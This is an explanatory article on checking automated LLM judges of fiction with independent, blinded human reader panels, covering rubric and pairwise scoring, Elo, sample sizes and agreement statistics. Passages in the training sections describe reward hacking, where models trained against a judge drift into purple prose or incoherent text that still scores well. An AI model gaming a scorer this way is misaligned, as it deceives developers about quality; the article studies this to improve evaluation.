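# Independent human evaluation of AI-written fiction as a check on automated judges

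## Why automated scores for fiction need a human check

Independent human evaluation of AI-written fiction means asking readers with no tie to a language model's developers to rate the stories it writes. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write stories of several thousand words on request. Their developers want to know whether one model writes better than another, and whether a round of training has made a model better or worse. They often have a second language model, called an automated judge, score a story or choose the better of two. Comparing the judge's scores with the ratings of a study's human readers, called its panel, shows how closely those scores track what readers think.

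A panel's ratings are evidence of how particular people responded to particular stories, but neither they nor any other measurement can settle a story's literary worth. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) point out in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* that scholars of narrative have no consensus on what makes a good story. Individual readers differ just as much. In *POLARIS*, a study that trained a small model to write fiction, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) paid two people with experience in copyediting or freelance writing to rate the model's stories from 1 to 5. One ghost story got a 4 from the first reader, who called it "deeply creative", and a 1 from the second, who did not think it was a ghost story. Still, most fiction is intended for people, and an automated score stands in for their response.

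### Two ways of judging a story

In rubric scoring, the judge receives one story and a rubric, which is a list of qualities with a range of points for each. Some of these prompts give little detail. *Writing-RL* (2025), a paper on training models to write at length, uses one that describes the model as an expert in assessing creative writing, requests scores from 0 to 20 on several metrics, and defines 20 as a masterpiece. The rubric that Rajendhran and colleagues wrote is much fuller. Six qualities, including narrative arc and depth of character, earn points. Ten faults, including predictability and overwrought language, lose points, and two catch-all entries cover anything else. Each range of points has a description. For voice, 0 to 4 points means prose that "could belong to almost any writer", and 13 to 15 means a strong and memorable style. The judge has to support its scores with short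 quotations from the story. The total is merits minus faults and can range from −159 to 108.

This is a shortened example of the output, with an invented story, rubric and scores. Suppose the prompt asked for a story about a ferry pilot's last crossing before a bridge opens.

| Quality | Points | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative arc | 13 of 20 | The quarrel with the last passenger builds well, but the fog lifts too conveniently |
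| Voice | 9 of 15 | "The river kept its own accounts" is distinctive; later pages are flatter |
| Character depth | 10 of 15 | The pilot lies about his age to keep the job, and the lie costs him |
| Over-explanation | −6 | "He understood now that every ending is a crossing" |
| Total | 26 of 50 | |

The other form is pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two stories, picks the better one and gives a reason, without scoring either. For example, Story A could be the ferry story and Story B a second attempt at the same prompt, in which the pilot makes the last run alone and drops one passenger's fare into the cash box. The judge might answer, "Story B is better because it implies its theme through the fare, while Story A states its theme in the last paragraph." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives prompt templates for both forms and describes a third, in which the judge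 compares the response with a reference answer. This third form suits factual questions better than fiction.

In pairwise judging, the order of the two stories can change the verdict, a well-known weakness. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) therefore showed their judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results. When Rajendhran and colleagues swapped the order for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, its verdict stayed the same for only 31% of pairs whose rubric scores, also given by Gemini, differed by 30 points or less. Gemini's pairwise choices also contradicted its rubric scores. It rated stories by Claude Opus 4.6 well above those by GPT-5.4-mini on the rubric (83.0 against 74.9), but chose the Claude stories in only 9% of pairwise comparisons. The researchers used a different judge for their pairwise rankings. A report that one model "scored higher" is therefore hard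 to interpret without knowing which judge was used and whether it scored stories on a rubric or compared them in pairs.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

A system's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons it wins, with a tie counted as half a win. Win rates can also be calculated from ratings of single stories. In the study by Rajendhran and colleagues, two readers scored stories one at a time, and the researchers then compared the scores prompt by prompt. Stories by Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, scored higher than those by the smaller Qwen3.5-9B in 22 of 40 comparisons, lower in 8 and the same in 10, giving it a win rate of (22 + 5) / 40, or 67.5%.

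With a dozen systems there are 66 such pairs, and a table of them is hard to take in. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, condenses the table into one number per system. Researchers fit the numbers so that the difference between any two systems predicts their win rate. If one system leads another by d points,

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A system rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the time, because 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) is about 0.64. Systems with equal ratings should each win 50% of the time.

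Only the differences between Elo ratings within the same pool are meaningful. Rajendhran and colleagues arbitrarily fixed their lowest-rated system at 800. Their own model, POLARIS-9B, scored 1658 in a pool of sixteen models and 1115 in a pool of five, with the same judge and benchmark, but its lead over the model they had started from was 315 points both times. Elo ratings from separate leaderboards therefore cannot be compared directly. A rating fitted to an automated judge's verdicts predicts more of that judge's verdicts, but testing whether it also predicts readers' choices requires collecting choices from readers.

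### Why developers rely on judges

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, but fiction has no answer key. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) and *StoryAlign* (2026), two papers on scoring stories for training, both start from this contrast. Older automatic measures counted the words that a story shared with a human-written reference. But there is no single correct way to tell a story, as Liu and colleagues observe, and a good one may share almost nothing with the reference. An automated judge needs no reference, and changing its criteria takes only a new prompt.

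The other reason to use an automated judge in training is that human readers are slower and more expensive. Rajendhran and colleagues hired readers who averaged 8 to 15 minutes per piece, and evaluating 60 pieces took about a week and cost $750. Training took 160 steps, and at each step the model wrote five stories for each of eight prompts, for a total of 6,400 stories. The automated judge scored them for about $60. At the readers' pace, one person would have needed roughly 850 to 1,600 hours to read each story once.

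Hiring more people would not have helped much either, because the model could not learn from its forty newest stories until all of them had scores. The run lasted about 48 hours, or about 18 minutes a step.

Some developers collect human preferences once and reuse them. They train a reward model, a model that learns from people's past choices to output a score, and then use that score to train another model. Fein and colleagues built a training set for this purpose from 43,827 pairs of stories on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer story prompts and vote on the results. In one common design the reward model gives each story a number r, and training reduces the quantity

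−log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The quantity shrinks as the preferred story's score rises above the other's. The curve is the same one that underlies Elo ratings, in different units. Human taste does enter a reward model, then, but at one remove: in this case it is the taste of Reddit voters, for stories that people posted before 2023. Rajendhran and colleagues chose a prompted judge partly because a reward model can go stale, as the stories under training drift away from the ones it learned from.

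### Measuring a model and training one

Developers use automated judges in two different ways. *LLM Review* (2026) used one only to measure. It tested whether language models write better science fiction when they criticise one another's drafts. GPT-4o scored each finished story from 0 to 5 on five aspects, such as character depth and world-building, and the study did not use the scores to change any model.

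In training, the score becomes a reward. The model writes several stories for one prompt, the judge scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make writing like the above-average stories more likely and writing like the rest less likely. The process then repeats with new stories from the adjusted model. Large commercial developers use similar methods. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the company's model ranks its own outputs by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. This ranking supplies the reward for creative writing, among other tasks. An obvious worry is self-preference, in which a judge favours text like its own. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using such judges for coding, search and other tasks as well, with several alternative rubrics to guard against reward hacking, in which a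 model gains points without gaining the quality that the points were meant to reflect.

A flaw in an automated judge can reward incoherent fiction. Rajendhran and colleagues found this when they tried a published benchmark whose formula gave five times the normal weight to one fault, forced poetry or metaphor. They had trained a model only to imitate human stories, and it wrote rambling, incoherent text. Because that text contained few forced metaphors, the model scored 41.9, ahead of the 32.2 scored by the model it was trained from. Recalculating the scores with equal weights was enough to remove the flaw, and it reversed the order, to 26.0 against 42.6.

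The flaw on the training side changed how the models wrote, so recalculating the scores could not undo it. While developing their rubric, the researchers noticed that models trained towards its positive qualities were producing purple prose. Vivid scenes and a distinctive voice earned points, and the models had kept adding ornament to get them. The researchers responded by adding overwrought language to the list of faults that the training would penalise. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the general point that training can amplify even a small systematic bias in the scores. If training continues long enough, the result may be over-optimisation, where the judge's score keeps rising after the quality it was meant to measure has stalled or begun to fall.

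An outside check is more pressing when the automated judge's scores were also used to train the model. A high score from that judge is weak evidence of good writing, since training would have raised the score whether the judge was rewarding good prose or a mannerism. Using a different judge for the final evaluation helps somewhat. Rajendhran and colleagues trained with Gemini 3 Flash and did most of their rubric scoring with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They also repeated the Gemini model's pairwise ranking of five models with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the two sets of Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.99. This agreement is reassuring about the quirks of any one company's model, but much less so about a preference that all the judges share. The researchers list shared blind spots among the limitations of their work. Another automated judge may have the same blind spots, so people need to read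 the stories at some point.

### Three questions about a human check

The first practical question is how to build a panel of readers that is a real check on automated scores. The developer of a model commonly recruits the readers, selects the stories and writes the questions, and each of those choices can bias the results. What the readers know can also bias them, for instance if they know that a machine wrote the story.

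A fair comparison of an automated judge with a human panel has to allow for disagreement among the readers. When two attentive readers give the same ghost story a 4 and a 1, no judge can agree with both.

The hardest of the three questions is what a difference between automated scores and readers' ratings means. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a judge's scores for human-written stories bore little relation to readers' ratings of them. The judge may be at fault in such a case, but tired readers could produce the same pattern, as could a rubric that the model and the readers interpret differently.

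## How to build an independent and blinded panel

Running a reader study involves paying for it, recruiting readers, choosing the prompts and stories, writing the questions, analysing the answers and deciding whether to publish them. A panel is independent if the model's developer does not control the recruitment, story selection, questions or analysis. Many studies are independent in only some of these respects.

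### Who controls the study

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding affects results, because companies with opposing interests have often tested the same drugs against each other. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials of the same sets of drugs and found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. In Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, Oostrom gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. All of these trials were double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug, so blinding did not remove the sponsor's advantage. Oostrom found that publication bias, which here means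 unwelcome results going unpublished, was an important part of the explanation.

A developer that runs five reader studies and publishes only the best one can make its model look better than it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents something close to this on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. A few companies could test many private versions of a model there and withhold the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If each of 27 versions had a true win rate of 50% and received 200 votes, each measured win rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of the 27 would on average be about two standard errors too high, so the developer could report a win rate of 57%.

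Control over the analysis is separate from funding, although the two often go together. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 trials and found that company analysts did the whole analysis in 125 of them. Results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those they funded with others. That difference is weaker evidence than Oostrom's, because companies may fund alone the trials of treatments they are most confident in.

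Recruitment matters because people rate work more favorably when they are dealing with its maker. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore and found that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. A developer that recruits its friends or customers risks the same bias. Customers have also already chosen the product, presumably because they like how it writes.

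The choice of prompts and stories probably gives a developer the most opportunity to influence the result. A model that writes quiet domestic scenes well but handles plot badly will do better if the prompts ask for quiet domestic scenes. The developer can also generate several stories per prompt and submit the best. Even a reasonable selection rule can limit how far a result generalizes. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), a study of story generation, used pairwise comparisons to test whether large differences in its automated scores matched clear human preferences. Agreement on such pairs is weak evidence of agreement on close ones, and a late round of training mostly produces close ones. An outsider can avoid these problems by writing the prompts after the developer has finished training, drawing one story per prompt at random and keeping failed stories in the sample.

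An outside evaluator needs access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. This matters a great deal for a check on training, where the useful comparison is between the model before and after training, because the developer may have the only copy of the earlier version.

### What the readers know

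Authorship blinding means that readers do not know whether a person or a model wrote a story, or which model. Objective blinding means that they do not know what the developer trained the model to do or what the study hopes to find. A study can blind readers to authorship but not to its objective. For example, if a developer trains a model to use fewer clichés and tells readers that the study is about clichés, they will look for clichés and mark stories down for them, even readers who would not otherwise have minded.

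Most recent studies of fiction are careful about what they tell readers about authorship. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, never told readers who wrote each text, because beliefs about AI writing can themselves bias judgements. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) told its 227 raters that any story might be by a person or an AI, but not which version of the experiment it came from or how the writing process worked. This approach is more candid and treats all the stories alike, though it may prompt some raters to look for signs of AI.

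Blinding a panel to the study's objective guards against what psychologists call a demand effect, in which participants work out what the researcher wants and supply it. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* traces the idea to the psychologist Martin Orne, who noticed how helpful research participants were. They believed in science and tried to be a "good subject".

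Researchers disagree about how much knowing the hypothesis affects participants in online studies. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, 2026) recruited 2,252 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and told some of them the hypothesis. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% named generosity as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. But the first group gave away 35 cents on average and the second gave 32, a difference that chance could easily produce. Earlier results were similar. Mummolo and Peterson (*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, 2018) tested more than 12,000 participants and found that revealing the hypothesis made no difference. De Quidt, Haushofer and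 Roth (*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, 2018) estimated that the typical effect across eleven tasks was no more than about 0.13 standard deviations.

Other experiments found large effects. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (2026), Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock gave 48 people pairs of functionally identical mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots, with one of each pair labelled "new". Up to 77% preferred the "new" one. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn found that telling people a chatbot had caring motives could make the same chatbot seem more trustworthy.

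These results conflict less than they seem to, because Woodley and colleagues told participants how the researchers expected people to behave, while Ma and colleagues changed what participants believed about the thing they were judging. A reader who hears that one of two models has learned to write subtler endings gets both kinds of information, and has to judge something much vaguer than how to divide a dollar. The reassuring results may therefore not hold for fiction.

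Even a small demand effect could matter. If readers' scores follow a bell curve, raising one model's scores by 0.13 standard deviations would move its win rate from 50% to about 54%. A rise of 0.2, roughly the largest effect that Woodley and colleagues thought plausible in their experiments, would move it to about 56%. A real improvement from a round of training may be no larger. Demand effects can also work against the result readers think the researchers want. Woodley and colleagues cite a study in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to the games. Readers who resent AI fiction might similarly score against the result they think the researchers want.

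Hiding a study's hypothesis from its participants (objective blinding) takes almost no effort. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, told volunteers that it was about how people use AI writing tools, which was true but broader than the hypothesis. At the end, it asked them what they thought the study was about, to find out who had guessed the hypothesis. Organizers of a fiction panel could truthfully tell readers that they are studying what people enjoy in short stories.

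### Giving readers the training rubric

Suppose a developer trains a model against an automated judge whose rubric rewards sensory detail, then gives the same rubric to a human panel. Readers who follow the rubric will also reward sensory detail, so their scores will agree with the judge's even if they don't prefer the stories that have more of it. The agreement shows only that people and the judge can apply the rubric in the same way, but the reason for asking people was to find out whether they prefer those stories.

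Giving readers the judge's rubric can inflate agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the judge's scores and the readers' scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with a perfect application of the rubric. If their errors are unrelated, the two sets of scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now suppose the readers instead rate how much they enjoyed each story, and enjoyment correlates with the rubric at only 0.4. If the judge tracks enjoyment only through the rubric, the correlation falls to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, half the earlier figure for the same judge and stories.

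*LLM Review* gave its nine student readers a rubric and told anyone unsure between two scores to choose the one that "best matches the rubric definitions". That instruction suits a test of whether an automated judge applies its rubric as people would, but it would be a mistake in a test of whether training on the rubric had improved the stories.

Readers find rubrics useful. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), English teachers rated stories with only one-line definitions of each quality, and they suggested that a standard rubric would make the work much easier. A sensible compromise is to record which story the reader preferred before showing more detailed questions. Someone who has not seen the training rubric should write those questions.

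### How blinding leaks

Hiding who wrote a text achieves little if readers can tell from the prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short imitations of famous authors by trained writers and by language models. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts from models that were only prompted, but 3% of those from models further trained on the author's books. Among the prompted excerpts, readers with training in creative writing were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like. Stylistic habits, chiefly the density of clichés, explained part of this preference. The readers' choices alone don't show whether they recognised a machine and penalised it or just disliked clichés.

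One partial remedy is to ask readers at the end which text they think a machine wrote. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) includes such a question about pairs of translations. The answers need careful interpretation, since a reader may guess "machine" for whichever text was worse.

Length is easier to control. If training has made a model's stories a third longer, readers will soon be able to tell them from the earlier version's, and some will prefer the longer story for its length alone. Chakrabarty and Dhillon held their writers to the length of the passage they were imitating. Karpinska and colleagues cut every story to at most 150 words, stopping at a full sentence, which evens out the lengths but can remove the story's ending. For whole stories, it is better to set a length in the prompt and check afterwards whether the longer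 story tended to win.

Headings, bold type and unusual punctuation can also identify a model, and a researcher can standardise most of these. A model's favourite names, images and sentence patterns have to stay, because they are part of what readers are judging. But a reader who sees thirty stories from one model will learn its habits, so it helps to limit how many each reader sees. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* gave each rater eight stories, each from a different chain of writers.

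### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Around 2020, researchers commonly got their human ratings from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers that had used it to evaluate generated text. Fourteen did not say how many people had rated each item, and 35 did not report pay. The researchers then tested the usual design by having three workers rate each of 200 story fragments from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Reddit users had written some of the fragments, and GPT-2, a 2019 model whose text often became incoherent, had generated the others.

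On three different days, the researchers gave the same human-written stories to different workers who had met the same entry requirements. The stories' average relevance score was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third, close to the 3.44 for GPT-2's stories. A researcher who collected ratings only on the third day could have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did. Since each day had different workers, the variation may have come from the workers rather than the day.

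Many workers had barely read the stories. The platform's timer overstated their working time, so the researchers measured the gaps between submissions instead. Dropping everyone with a median gap below 40 seconds removed about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. In the second day's ratings, it raised the average coherence of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33. That change is about four times the difference between the human stories and GPT-2's before the exclusion, so an analyst who chose a filter after seeing the results could change them substantially.

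The workers distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's much better when they saw them side by side. They rated relevance at 3.49 for the human stories and 2.70 for GPT-2's, and coherence at 3.83 for the human stories and 3.39 for GPT-2's. Three English teachers saw the difference without a side-by-side comparison, rating relevance at 3.82 for the human stories and 2.54 for GPT-2's. However, the teachers rated all the human stories first and all of GPT-2's a week later, so the order could account for some of the gap.

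Later studies have fixed much of this. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 516 lay readers through Prolific and required written reasons for their judgements. They collected 19 or 21 lay judgements per pair, whereas Karpinska and colleagues had three ratings per story. But agreement has remained low. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the lay readers' agreement about writing quality was 0.08 for the prompted excerpts and 0.12 for those from models with further training. The task has also become harder in one respect, because current models rarely blunder in the ways that made GPT-2's text easy to identify.

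Participants can now paste both stories into a chatbot and copy its answer, which turns the panel into another automated judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran readers' written reasons through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them.

### Recruiting and screening

Researchers can hire readers through general platforms such as Prolific or freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, or they can recruit volunteers. Volunteers are cheap and often care about fiction, but they select themselves, so a call for people interested in AI writing will attract AI enthusiasts and opponents but few people who simply like good stories.

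The most common screening rule, a high approval rate on earlier tasks, excludes almost nobody. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers had approval rates of 98% or more, because most employers don't reject bad work. Woodley and colleagues note that Prolific removes most participants who fall below 97%. A short paid trial in which readers answer a few questions about a passage is a better test, and it also gives them practice. The teachers reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle into a consistent scale, and many paid readers never see that many.

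There is a good case for recruiting people who know the genre, because someone who has never read a romance novel cannot tell whether its plot is fresh or clichéd. The translation study hired 15 keen readers, who reported reading between 12 and 120 books a year, and matched them where possible to genres they liked. However, such readers are harder to find, may recognise a model's habits sooner, and represent a narrower public. Fantasy readers are the right panel for testing a developer's claim that its model writes better fantasy. To test a claim about fiction in general, a study needs several groups of genre readers or a broad sample, and should say which it used.

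### Presenting the stories

The minimum reading time needs to fit the length of the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Reading two 450-word excerpts in 30 seconds would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute, about seven times an ordinary reading speed, so the rule excludes only people who did not try to read them. A 2,000-word story takes about eight minutes at 250 words a minute, and a four-minute minimum would still allow for fast readers. A requirement to write two or three sentences of explanation, with details from the story, is harder to meet without reading.

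Short excerpts save money but limit what a panel can conclude. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that passages of up to 450 words may not reflect plot, structure or character development. The translation study used longer excerpts, which readers first compared whole and then, after a day's break, chunk by chunk. This produced 30 comparisons of whole excerpts and 772 of chunks. The chunk comparisons are weaker evidence than 772 independent judgements would be, because the same 15 people made them all about the same few books.

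A panel can collect ratings, pairwise choices, or both, as *Steering Readerly Dynamics* did. Pairwise choices work well for testing whether training improved a model, because readers see both stories and do not have to keep a consistent scale of their own. But a model can win 60% of its comparisons and still write dull stories if the stories it is compared with are also dull. Ratings give some idea of how good the stories are, and are easier to compare with an automated judge's rubric scores.

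In either case, a computer should shuffle the order separately for each reader. Otherwise, tiredness and practice would affect some stories more than others. Chakrabarty and colleagues randomised both the order of the pairs and which excerpt appeared on the left.

Before collecting any data, the researchers should preregister the study by publishing a dated record of its hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analysis. Chakrabarty and colleagues did so on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and listed where they later departed from the plan. Preregistration stops an analyst from choosing the most convenient reading-time filter after seeing the data. Oostrom suggests that it may also reduce the sponsor's advantage in drug trials, since anyone who checks the registry can see which registered trials were never published.

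### How many readings a study needs

Suppose a study asks whether readers prefer stories from the trained model to stories from the earlier version. If they are indifferent, the win rate is 50%. If the true rate is p, the number of independent comparisons needed is approximately

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the study's power, the chance of detecting a real preference, at 80%. For a true preference of 60%, n is about 194. For 55%, it is about 780, because halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples n.

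These figures assume that every comparison is independent, which is false when several people read the same pair. If one story has a wonderful ending, most of its readers will notice. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of readers per pair and r is the correlation between their answers. With ten readers and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the study needs 2.8 times as many readings. The table shows what happens with other numbers of readers at the same correlation.

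| Readers per pair | Design effect | Readings to detect 60% | Pairs | Readings to detect 55% | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 194 | 194 | 780 | 780 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 272 | 91 | 1,092 | 364 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 543 | 55 | 2,184 | 219 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 931 | 47 | 3,744 | 188 |

Adding readers cannot make up for having too few stories. If readers' judgments of the same pair have a correlation of r, then k pairs never give more information than k/r independent comparisons, however many people read each pair. When r is 0.2, thirty pairs give at most as much information as 150 independent comparisons, which is too little to reliably detect a 60% preference even with a thousand readers.

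For a simple win rate, then, using many stories with few readers each is the efficient choice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found the same in simulations that compared two models against human judgements. More items worked better when the measure counted wins, while more ratings per item worked better when it measured the size of errors. A study that also checks whether the judge was right about individual stories needs several readers for each, to find out how much people disagree. A pilot can set the number. *PainterBench* (2026), which collects ratings of drawings, tried its procedure on 30 drawings and settled on 12 ratings each.

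Repeated answers from one reader also need a correction, because a harsh reader tends to be harsh on every story. Chakrabarty and colleagues grouped each person's judgements when calculating their margins of error. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which used ratings of harmful or offensive text, found that accounting for raters' habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

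### What independence costs

Reading two stories of 2,000 words and answering a few questions takes about 20 minutes, so the 543 readings in the table would take 181 hours. They would cost about $2,700 at the $15 an hour that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid lay readers, or $6,300 at the $35 an hour that *Steering Readerly Dynamics* paid. Detecting a 55% preference with ten readers per pair would cost roughly $11,000 to $25,000 before platform fees, which is a significant expense for a graduate student but not for a large AI company.

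Recruiting strangers adds little to the cost of a panel. Karpinska and colleagues paid $187.50 for teachers from their own networks to rate 200 stories, $262.50 for teachers hired through Upwork, and $144 for Mechanical Turk workers. The two groups of teachers gave comparable results, so using acquaintances seems to have done no harm in that study, where nobody had a product to defend.

Developers will often have to provide the larger sums. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is testing. The companies would still share an interest in results that flatter them all. Where one developer pays directly, the contract has to do more to protect the panel's independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside reviewers working inside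 AI companies, warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they hope for more work. It suggests rotating evaluators and making them disclose conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. A panel that could not get the earlier version of a model would then say so publicly.

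If a study cannot be fully independent of the developer, accepting the developer's money is probably the easiest compromise, provided that the fee is fixed in advance and does not depend on the result. It matters more that outsiders control the stories and that the researchers have an unconditional right to publish. Otherwise, the developer can choose what the readers see and whether their judgments are published.

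## Comparing readers' ratings with a judge's scores

A finished study has both readers' ratings and a judge's scores for the same stories. Several statistics can summarise how well the two match, and the same data can show close agreement on one statistic and poor agreement on another.

### Measures of agreement

For pairwise comparisons, the simplest measure is the percentage of pairs in which the judge and the readers pick the same story. Guessing gets 50%, so the 73% and 78% in LitBench are only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. But perfect agreement may be impossible. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of readers prefer the more popular story. A judge that always picks the more popular story will agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and two randomly chosen readers will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

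Researchers can compare readers' ratings with a judge's scores by calculating a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the stories that readers rate highly also get high scores from the judge. Pearson's r, the ordinary version, uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of story pairs that the judge and the readers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.25 therefore means that they put 62.5% of pairs in the same order. Values of different coefficients are not directly comparable. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.50, rho is about 0.48 but tau is only about 0.33.

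A judge that adds three points to every reader's rating still has a perfect correlation with the readers, so correlation is not enough if a developer wants to know how much a model has improved. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked pieces of computer code much as a human rater did (rho = 0.77), but the gap it reported between two kinds of code was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. Rank correlation doesn't measure this difference. The only human rater saw 20 pairs, so either the judge or the rater could be wrong about the size of the gap.

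Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance when the judge and a reader sort stories into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A reader and a judge can agree on most stories and still have a kappa of 0. Suppose each accepts 90 of 100 stories as publishable, with 81 stories accepted by both and one rejected by both. They agree on 82% of the stories, but two people who each accepted 90 stories at random would also agree on 82% on average (0.9² + 0.1²).

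Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so for ratings researchers usually weight it by the size of the disagreement. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of gender stereotypes in AI-written children's stories, found weighted kappas of only 0.18 to 0.36 between a judge and human raters on four criteria. The raters agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for any number of raters, so vague criteria probably don't explain the judge's low agreement with them.

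The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences among the stories. Researchers mostly use it to measure how consistently different readers rate the same stories, which is called inter-rater reliability. One common form falls if a reader is always a point harsher than the others, even if everyone ranks the stories identically, so it is too strict for a study that only needs a ranking. An ICC can also describe the reliability of one reader's ratings or of the average of several readers' ratings, and the average is more reliable, so an "ICC of 0.5" is hard to interpret on its own.

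### Whole systems and single stories

System-level agreement compares the readers' and the judge's average scores for each system, while item-level agreement compares their scores for individual stories. A judge can rank the systems perfectly and still be nearly useless on single stories, as in this invented example with four stories from each of three systems. The readers' and the judge's scores are listed in the same story order.

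| System | Readers' ratings | Average | Judge's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 6 | 7, 3, 9, 5 | 6 |
| B | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | 4, 8, 2, 6 | 5 |
| C | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 7, 3 | 4 |

The averages match exactly, but Spearman's rho between the readers' ratings and the judge's scores is only 0.11 over the twelve stories. In pairs of stories by the same system, the judge scores the readers' favourite higher exactly half the time, which is no better than chance.

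Real stories show a similar pattern. In their survey of narrative methods, Liu and colleagues report that judges' ratings correlate highly with people's when ranking story generators, but only weakly or moderately on individual stories. Their source is *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024), in which four language models rated 1,056 short stories on six qualities, including coherence, surprise and empathy. Three people had already rated each story. For the best judge, a small model called Beluga-13B, Kendall's tau with the human ratings averaged 0.70 for ranking generators and 0.25 for single stories. Individual readers had a tau of 0.73 with the panel's average for ranking generators, which is slightly too high because the average included their own ratings.

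Beluga-13B was also very consistent. When Chhun and colleagues asked it for the same rating three times, the ICC of the averaged answers was 0.80 to 0.93, compared with 0.28 to 0.56 for the three human readers. But this consistency doesn't mean its ratings were accurate, and a tau of 0.25 shows that they often disagreed with the readers' ratings.

The system-level result may not apply to newer models. It covers only about ten systems, most from the era of GPT-2, when generated stories varied from passable to incoherent. Such large differences in quality make systems easy to rank. For example, Beluga-13B gave the human-written stories an average of 3.42 out of 5 and those from HINT, one of the older generators, 1.49.

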